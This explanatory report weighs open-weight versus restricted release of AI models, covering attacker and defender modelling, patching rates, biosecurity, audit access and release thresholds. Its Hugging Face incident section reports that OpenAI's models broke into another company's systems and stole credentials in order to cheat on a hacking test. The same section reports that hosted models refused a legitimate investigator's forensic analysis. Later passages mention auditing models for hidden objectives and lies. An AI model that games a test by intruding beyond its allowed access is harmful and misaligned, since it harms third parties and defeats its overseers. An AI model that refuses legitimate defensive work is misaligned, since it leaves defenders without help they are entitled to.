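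How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing a software flaw usually turns out better for defenders, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret would have protected people less than it seemed to.

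Both sides of the GPT-2 debate drew on this experience with software. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who published a replication, criticised the delay of several months, noting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison misleading because AI is often used to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used it to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, but they did not consider the scientific and economic benefits of publication in this judgement.

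By 2026, the main dispute was about models that find software flaws, which should be the easiest case for defenders. A researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the software's maker time to fix it before telling the public. But publishing a model that finds flaws lets anyone search for thousands that nobody has fixed yet. This precedent would support publishing such a model only after defenders had fixed most of the flaws it could find.

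### Three groups and four policies

Commey built a mathematical model of who is delayed when a developer withholds an AI model, using three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a competitor's model. Casual attackers misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks.

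The developer chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access: the model stays hosted or goes only to approved users.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model, and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights at once, with refusals and other default protections.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes them at once without those protections.

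Commey assumes that while the developer withholds the model, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, for an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. Defenders find them at a rate of 0.70 a year, for an average wait of about 17 months. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t). After one year, it is 39% for the skilled attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given both groups the model immediately, so it would have raised the chance of having the ability after a year by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 points for the defenders. The defenders gain more because they are less likely to have found a substitute by then.

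By the same reasoning, restriction gives more time with the ability to whichever group, skilled attackers or defenders, has the higher rate, because that group tends to get its substitute first. Commey adds up the time each group has the ability over the whole future, counting later years for less. With the illustrative rates, skilled attackers have the ability for 73% of the weighted time under restriction, and defenders for 67%.

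The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, perhaps because defenders can sign up for a hosted service. Publication adds 82 percentage points to the attackers' chance and 22 to the defenders'. The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to both groups. If it is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publication can add more to the attackers' abilities even when attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders.

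The calculation assumes that each group searches independently, which is hard to reconcile with the releases of 2026. When another developer publishes a strong model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the calculation excludes such shared events. These events shrink the attackers' lead, which then depends on other routes, such as stolen weights and false accounts, and on who has the hardware and skill to use a download.

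### Casual attackers can reverse the result

Casual attackers don't steal weights or build competing models, so they almost never find a substitute for a withheld model. Publishing the model therefore gives them nearly its full benefit.

Suppose defenders do as much good with the ability as skilled attackers do harm, and casual attackers as a group do one-tenth as much harm as skilled ones. After a year, publication has added 0.50 units of protection, but also 0.39 units of harm from skilled attackers and 0.10 from casual ones, so the protection and harm almost cancel out. If casual attackers instead do one-fifth as much harm as skilled ones, with the skilled attackers' head start unchanged, publication adds 0.59 units of harm and becomes the worse choice.

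Showing that hostile states already have a substitute therefore answers only part of the objection to open weights. Commey argues, against restriction, that withholding a model doesn't reduce a state's abilities if the state already has an equally good one. The developer then has to justify the disadvantage to defenders by the other harm that withholding the model prevents.

Default safeguards matter in this model mainly because they deter casual attackers. At the baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective, while skilled attackers remove them. The 62% may be too high for a popular AI model, because casual attackers may be able to download a version whose refusals somebody has already removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the search term for such versions.

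### The chance that a defender-first window works

Giving defenders the model first doesn't protect anyone until they have used it to repair something and put the repair into service. In Commey's model, a window succeeds if a typical selected defender finishes before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of success is:

P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which skilled attackers find substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years. The first part, m/(m+s), is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

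Commey's illustrative values are m = 2.5, which corresponds to an average deployment time of almost five months, and s = 0.95. The first part is then 2.5/3.45, or about 0.72. For an eleven-day window, t is 0.03 and the second part is about 0.10, so P is about 0.07. For six months, the second part is about 0.82 and P is about 0.60. A year raises P only to 0.70, and no window can raise it above 0.72, because attackers sometimes win the race however long the developer waits.

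Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted model. If 1,000 organisations had received a similar model with the same delay before the weights were released, about 70 of them on average would have been protected in time. Attackers' speed, s, hardly affects this figure, because the main problem with a very short window is that defenders don't have time to finish. Doubling s leaves the eleven-day result at about 0.07, although it lowers the six-month result to 0.51.

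A long window can fail too. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the public release to results such as tested patches and protected systems. The formula leaves out faulty repairs and the chance that a selected defender leaks the model, both of which would make a window less useful.

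### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares the four policies by giving each a single score. The score is the general benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, minus expected harm and a penalty for being unable to withdraw published weights. All four baseline scores are negative, but only the differences between them matter.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for every input.

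| Policy | Baseline score | Best in the 2,048 settings | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but this is not a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Its advantage is small and comes partly from postponing casual misuse and the losses from irreversible release, not just from giving defenders a head start.

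The percentages are shares of the settings that Commey chose to try, not the probability that a policy is best in the real world. Safeguarded open weights lead clearly with the original ranges but are almost level with controlled access when the ranges widen. Controlled access is the best policy in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, and in 38% in the highest quarter. The general benefits of openness affect the result about as much as the attackers' speed does, although they have little to do with security.

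Some assumptions that favour openness are the same in all 2,048 settings. One is defensive reach, which covers the number of defenders and the variety of software and places they protect. It is set at 0.18 for controlled access and 1.00 for open weights. The 0.18 is reasonable for a programme with 50 partners, but it may be too low for one that accepts individual researchers and volunteer maintainers online. A hosted provider could improve its score by admitting more defenders, but the settings don't include that case.

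Commey lists what someone would have to measure before using the model to make a decision. Nobody has good figures for how long skilled attackers or ordinary defenders take to find an adequate substitute, or how long defenders then take to deploy protection. The harm from people who could attack only because of a public release is also unknown, as are the additional protection from wider participation and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Without those figures, people can use the model to identify which facts would change a decision, but not to determine which policy is right.

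### When hosted models refused a defender

An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives one example of a refusal. The company discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

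Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It finished the analysis in hours and said this would usually take days.

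The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which were taking a hacking test. OpenAI wrote that the models inferred Hugging Face might have solutions to the test and broke in to cheat. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the restrictions on public models affected only the defender. Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

This incident supports the claim that restrictions can delay defenders more than attackers, at least during an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was already public and several months behind the best closed models. The attack also came from inside a leading laboratory, so a rule about publishing weights would not have prevented it. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the incident was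 "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

Commey suggests two other remedies. An organisation could receive a private copy of an unpublished model, or a provider could offer identified investigators an emergency mode with fewer filters and full logging. The emergency mode would solve the refusal problem, but investigators would still have to send their data to the provider.

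### How fast people repair what AI finds

The deployment rate m is the easiest of the model's inputs to compare with evidence, because several organisations have counted fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an earlier count by the security company Tuskira, in which maintainers had fixed about 6% of 1,596 reported flaws. The share fixed has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known fix has roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Both counts miss some unannounced fixes.

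Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so indifference did not cause the delay. Anthropic's scans were finding about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers were fixing about 1.5. Many maintainers also have to sort through other people's worthless AI-generated reports. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they received so many bad submissions. Google suspended a similar scheme on 1 October.

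Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust it. Anthropic's dashboard now includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check that the details Anthropic later publishes match what it recorded. They still can't examine most of the flaws.

Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because they could change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

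AI can also help write the fixes, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complicated real vulnerabilities in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The researchers chose hard cases, and stronger models have come out since, so the results may understate what AI can do.

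After a maintainer releases a fix, users still have to install it. The security company Palo Alto Networks says this takes 55 days on average, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Tuskira estimated three to five months from the private report of a flaw to a working repair inside a large organisation. These figures can replace the illustrative value of m in the window formula, while s stays at 0.95.

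| Average time to deploy protection | m | Success in 11 days | Success in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days (installation only) | 6.6 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| About 5 months (Commey's value) | 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Commey's guess is close to the slow end of Tuskira's estimate. The first row is too optimistic for a new model, because the 55 days are counted from when a fix exists. Even the last row may be optimistic for open-source software, where most of the reported flaws have no fix. On any of these figures, a window of less than two weeks protects few organisations, while six months could protect many.

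A released fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw in the few lines that changed, which takes much less skill than discovering it from scratch. A model well behind the best ones may be good enough for this, so withholding the strongest model may do little to protect people who install updates late.

### What attackers have done with the flaws so far

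The number of unrepaired flaws would matter less if attackers rarely used them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 publicly listed flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, leading models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

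The low figure is encouraging, but it covers only the first half of 2026, when Anthropic was restricting its strongest model and GLM-5.3 did not yet exist. It could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restrictions were working. Attackers also don't announce the flaws they find, so the list can't show how many they are keeping secret. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

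VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to independently find many of the flaws that are still waiting for a fix, and warns that attackers may find them too. Each month of delay in fixing them therefore reduces the advantage defenders got from early access.

While repairing flaws is this much slower than finding them, publishing another strong flaw-finding model will often help attackers more than defenders in the short run. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Overworked maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so another tool that finds flaws helps them little. Companies with their own programmers can make better use of one, but many of them can get the same help from a hosted model.

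### Why biology may be harder to defend

Software developers can send the same fix to millions of machines, but Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology has nothing comparable. A virus spreads by itself, while a defence requires people to detect the virus, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to large populations. In his July 2026 reply for Anthropic, he called this a multi-year task even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production.

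Cost and choice of pathogen also favour the attacker. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* estimates that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response systems cost billions. Defenders have to prepare for all of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while an attacker can choose one and fail repeatedly before succeeding.

Suppose protection takes three years on average, so m is 0.33, and s is still 0.95. By the window formula, a six-month window then has a 12% chance of success, and even an unlimited one has only a 26% chance. Giving vaccine researchers a model a few months early could still be worthwhile, but it would be a poor justification for publishing the weights afterwards.

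Amodei's argument mainly concerns casual attackers. People with the skill to make a biological weapon have usually spent years building a career and have a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random seldom have the skill or discipline. He fears that AI could guide someone through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

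He is more hopeful about hacking. He thinks defence might keep up with attack if people invest enough in it, and attacks are much less likely to kill. He also names some biological defences that could change the balance, including better air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines. Clean air would work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. But a city can install air filters without a model's weights, so this kind of defence gives little reason to publish the weights.

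The argument is weakest on how often anyone would attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy". Amodei himself thinks the best objection is that few disturbed people may have the patience for a process that takes months, even with help. He replies that some terrorists do plan for years, and that one success could kill millions.

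### How supporters of open weights reply

Microsoft's open letter argues that open weights let many teams find and repair flaws. The figures on patching only partly support this. More teams help when each can repair its own code, as the Claude Security customers did, but much less when they all send reports to the same few volunteers. The letter doesn't discuss biology.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) argued that the cost of running the largest models would keep most attackers from using them. Its rough guess was that a model like Mythos Preview might need about 100 high-end processors, at around $10,000 a day. It also said the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models matched closed ones was useful because it gave people time to prepare. Both protections have since proved weaker than the article suggested, judging by the short lag that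 AISI measured in July and the cheap attack that GLM-5.3-Flash built.

Interconnects made a stronger argument when it objected that the world should not have to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. Outsiders with a strong open model can test at least some of that company's claims. The article also admitted that a model's hacking ability might eventually make some releases hard to justify.

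In biology, supporters of open weights can point out that defenders sometimes need a model without the usual refusals. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, may want AI to recognise dangerous requests, which a model that refuses to discuss pathogens can't do well. This is a good reason to give such companies special access. The weights would need to be published only if the companies couldn't get that access or couldn't send their customers' orders to an outside provider.

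A different reply accepts some of the danger but opposes restrictions in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, whose author is neutral about open weights, argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Governments would react to the first small disasters, such as a costly wave of hacking or an anthrax attack with two victims, well before anything worse happened. The essay notes that most known attempts at bioterrorism have killed nobody.

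This argument is more persuasive for hacking than for bioterrorism. Hacking happens every day, so it would give early warning, but bioterrorism is so rare that a large attack might come without a small one first. The essay's author recognises this as the strongest counterargument, but expects hacking alone to get governments' attention. However, a government that reacted by banning open weights could stop only later releases.

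## What researchers and users lose without the weights and data

Keeping a model on the developer's servers also limits people whose work has nothing to do with attack or defense. A linguist may want to know why a model makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, and a clinic may want to keep using the exact model it tested. What they lose depends on which parts of the model the developer shares, and often on whether they could afford to use those parts.

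### What a scientist can do at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether a language model changes its answers to please a user who mentions being conservative or liberal.

A scientist who can only query a model can write hundreds of pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's politics, and compare the replies. A systematic difference shows that the user's politics affect the replies, but if there is none, an effect may still appear with prompts the scientist didn't try. Some APIs also return the probability of each possible next word, which can reveal shifts too small to change the reply.

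If the API allows fine-tuning, the scientist can train the model on examples of frank answers and measure how much of the effect goes away. But the provider chooses the training method, may reject the examples, and doesn't show what changed inside the model.

With the weights, the scientist can record activations, the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something (here, the user's politics) from those numbers. If no good probe can do this, the model probably isn't using the information, and the probes' failure is stronger evidence of that than any number of matching replies. If a probe succeeds, the scientist can alter the activations and see whether the replies change.

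The scientist needs the training data to learn where the effect came from. They can search it for conversations in which people flatter each other, remove those, retrain the model and compare the two versions. The weights alone don't allow this, because they contain no list of the training texts.

### When a hosted model changes

A scientist who has a model's weights can archive them with the paper, so another team can try to reproduce the result on the same model ten years later. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can change the model behind an API without notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a compressed or weaker model without telling anyone, and that an update during an evaluation can invalidate the earlier results.

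In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early code-writing model whose name it has since reused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied. They could still run those experiments for a time, but OpenAI could end their access whenever it liked.

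In 2023, scientists disagreed about whether GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that the model's accuracy when asked whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a program that can't do any mathematics would score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that the drop reflected a change in behaviour, which people were mistaking for a loss of ability.

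Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The drop was still substantial, but much smaller than the first figures suggested. The researchers traced part of it to the June version not working through the problem step by step when the prompt asked it to. That doesn't prove the model had lost the skill. Outsiders could compare only the replies, and only while OpenAI kept both versions running. With both sets of weights, they could have looked for the cause, and could still do so today.

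Results can differ even when the weights are published. Many users run the model through a hosting company, which may compress it to save money, and compression can lower its performance. Careful researchers therefore have to record which copy of the model they used and at what numerical precision.

### What open training data adds

EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, made it possible to study how a model changes during training. The 16 models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All models in a series were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model, along with tools to reconstruct exactly what text it had been trained on by any point.

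One experiment tested whether a model is more likely to memorise text from late in training, since less text follows that could overwrite it. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were about equally common throughout the training order, so a developer can't protect private text by placing it early. The test requires knowing what the model was trained on and in what order, so researchers couldn't have run it with the weights alone.

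The researchers also retrained models from a checkpoint near the end of training, replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Having the checkpoint let the researchers study the cause of a bias without paying for a full training run.

Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace can search those trillions of tokens within seconds for exact matches to text in a model's reply. A user can check whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem was already in the data. Such a tool would have helped Irregular, which had to examine GLM-5.3's test runs to judge how far the model was relying on memorised code.

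Some discoveries require access to the training data but not the model. Casper and colleagues cite two dataset audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Querying a model trained on that material might never have revealed it.

Developers who hold back their data over privacy or copyright could still let people search it without giving them a copy. Solaiman and colleagues mention a tool that does this for ROOTS, the text collection used to train BLOOM. Searching is enough to find out whether a particular text is in the collection, but not to retrain the model without that text.

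The largest Pythia model has less than 1/200 as many parameters as Kimi K3, so some findings from it may not apply to the larger model. Most universities also can't afford to retrain even a model the size of Olmo 3. Scientists usually work out causes on small open models, then query or probe large ones to see whether they behave similarly.

### Why auditors want more than queries

An auditor looks for specific problems in a model or in the way a company built it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call query access, or black-box access, the minimum for an audit. Query access works on any kind of system, and the results accurately reflect what the system does in use.

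Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out. An auditor who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter is catching its mistakes. A company that knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

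With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt most increase the chance of a bad answer, instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts developed this way on open models and then tried on the closed ones. Published weights therefore help both auditors and attackers find weaknesses in closed models.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only an API did not. Goyal and colleagues then measured how much internal access helps in three simulated audits.

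- **Fairness.** The auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups on average. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger analysis program reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The replies already contain the answer, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them.
- **Faked replies.** The auditor has to notice when a company reports the model's response to a different input. With only the model's final yes-or-no answers, the detector scored 0.50, which is guessing (1 would be perfect). Seeing the raw score and the internal layers added about 0.19 in total.
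- **Lies.** The auditor has to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. A detector that had learned from 3,000 conversations without internal access scored 0.90. One with a single internal layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations, and 0.98 after 3,000.

So the case for deep access is strong for detecting deception but weak for detecting simple discrimination. Even with full access, though, the lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, and on some of them more access made it perform worse. The first two audits also used tiny models that Goyal and colleagues had trained. They could run the third on real language models because Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published the weights.

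### Auditors inside the company

A company can give a few auditors what it withholds from everyone else, so none of this requires publication. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do it safely. Auditors can send their analysis programs to the company's servers, as Shevlane also suggested, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. They can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Or they can sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suspect that staff are a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

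Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, access to model internals, training data and internal test results was highly limited and depended on the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They thought companies could offer the middle level immediately, but treated full access to a model's internals as more experimental. Full access would probably also require giving evaluators more than 20 working days.

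The main examples since then involve METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three METR researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

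In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

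Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that evidence and report their conclusions, some of which have already been unwelcome. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded.

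METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

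Selected access therefore gives a few people a deeper look than open weights give the public. Both sides of the debate tend to overestimate how well one can replace the other. Anyone can repeat a test on published weights and correct the first team's mistakes, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with METR's report. But METR could not have learned from the weights how Anthropic's staff use AI in their work, so auditors of an open-weight developer need internal records too.

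The weak point of outside audits is the auditors' independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their evaluators. A scientist who downloads a model doesn't need to be chosen by the developer and can't lose access by publishing unfavorable results.

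### A model can be available without being usable

Most people want a model's help with a letter, a lesson plan or a spreadsheet, and will never inspect its activations. Being able to use the model matters more to them than being able to download it. Solaiman's gradient describes what a developer makes available, but she later concluded that availability alone doesn't make a model usable. *Beyond Release*, which she wrote with colleagues, lists three things that do make an available model usable.

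The first is resources, including hardware, electricity and the price per word. In early 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running even a compressed version took at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000. The second is technical usability. Anyone can use a chat window without training, but running downloaded weights requires someone who can set up servers. The third is utility, meaning whether the model can do what a particular person needs. The eight languages listed in Llama 3.1's documentation did not include Amharic, which tens of millions of people in Ethiopia speak, while DeepSeek v3's list did include it.

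By these measures a closed model can reach more people than an open one. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman described asking a conference audience that year who had used a language model through a text box and who had run one themselves. Far fewer had run one, even though they had come to hear about AI. She added that ease of use also helps people with bad intentions. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

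### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to its Hugging Face page. Different tokens use different parameters, so the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion in fast memory.

The 64 or more accelerators (specialised processors) that Moonshot's launch announcement recommends are meant for serving many users efficiently, and Kimi K3 can run on far fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, gives a recipe for eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, on which the model barely fits. With the older B200, it takes at least 16. AMD got it running on eight of its own processors. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a post on Hugging Face, a user reported success with 16 of Nvidia's older H200 processors. Eight would not have been enough, because each has 141 gigabytes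 of memory, for a total of 1,128, and the weights take up about 1,560.

Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so 16 would cost about $512,000, before servers and electricity. The same money would buy about 34 billion tokens of output from Moonshot's own API at $15 per million, enough for a million tokens a day for more than 90 years. K3 is also free to use on a phone through Moonshot's app.

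For ordinary use, the app is much the better choice. But the student gets whatever version Moonshot is running that day, sends every question to its servers, and can't look inside the model. People who need to avoid any of these limits can rent processors and run the model themselves. If a cloud company charged $4 an hour for each H200 (an assumed price), 16 would cost about $10,750 a week. That is too much for a hobbyist, but many university laboratories could afford it for an experiment they couldn't run on a closed model.

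### Whether open weights democratise AI

Supporters often say that open weights democratise AI, which can mean that more people can use a good model or that more people can decide how a model works. K3's free app, which came out before the weights, accounted for most of the increase in use. Open weights give more people control over how a model works, but mainly in organisations with engineers and a budget.

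Smaller versions of a model let more people run it themselves. DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1, made by distillation, and the one with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. A teacher with no internet connection can use it, which no hosted service allows. But it is a different and weaker model than R1, so a scientist can't assume that findings about one apply to the other.

Third-party hosting helps more people, because customers who dislike one host can move to another without changing models. However, they must again trust a provider with their data and with the exact version it runs. Commey argues that people have effective access to K3 only once they also have the other things they need to use it. Cheaper computing power would therefore do as much to democratise K3 as publishing its weights did.

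### Which benefits need which kind of access

| What someone wants to do | The least they need |
|---|---|
| Use a strong model for everyday work | Cheap hosted access in their own language |
| Measure whether a product treats groups differently | Hosted access with enough queries |
| Repeat an experiment years later | Weights, or a provider that keeps the exact version running |
| Study a model's internal activity | Weights, or a service that runs outsiders' analysis programs |
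| Work offline or on records that must not leave the building | Weights and suitable hardware |
| Find private or illegal material in the training data | The data, or a good search tool for it |
| Test what caused a behaviour | The data, the training code and preferably checkpoints |
| Check a company's safety decisions | Its staff and internal records |

Several of these needs can be met without publication, but the substitutes for weights and data last only as long as the company cooperates. OpenAI's handling of Codex shows that a company may withdraw them with little notice.

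Retired models would be a good place to start publishing more. When a company shuts down a version that open-weight models have already overtaken, publishing its weights would add little risk and would let scientists recheck every study that used it. The company could still object that the weights would reveal trade secrets or personal details the model had memorised. An auditor with access to the training data could check the claim about personal details.

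## Who decides how far a release goes

The company that trains a model has usually decided who may use it and whether to publish the weights. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the leading American developers had written rules for these decisions, and in June the US government intervened in two releases within two weeks.

### Thresholds for release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

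Astra's hacking skills made it the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws.

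OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, it judged them good enough and said it would release the model soon, though at first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities.

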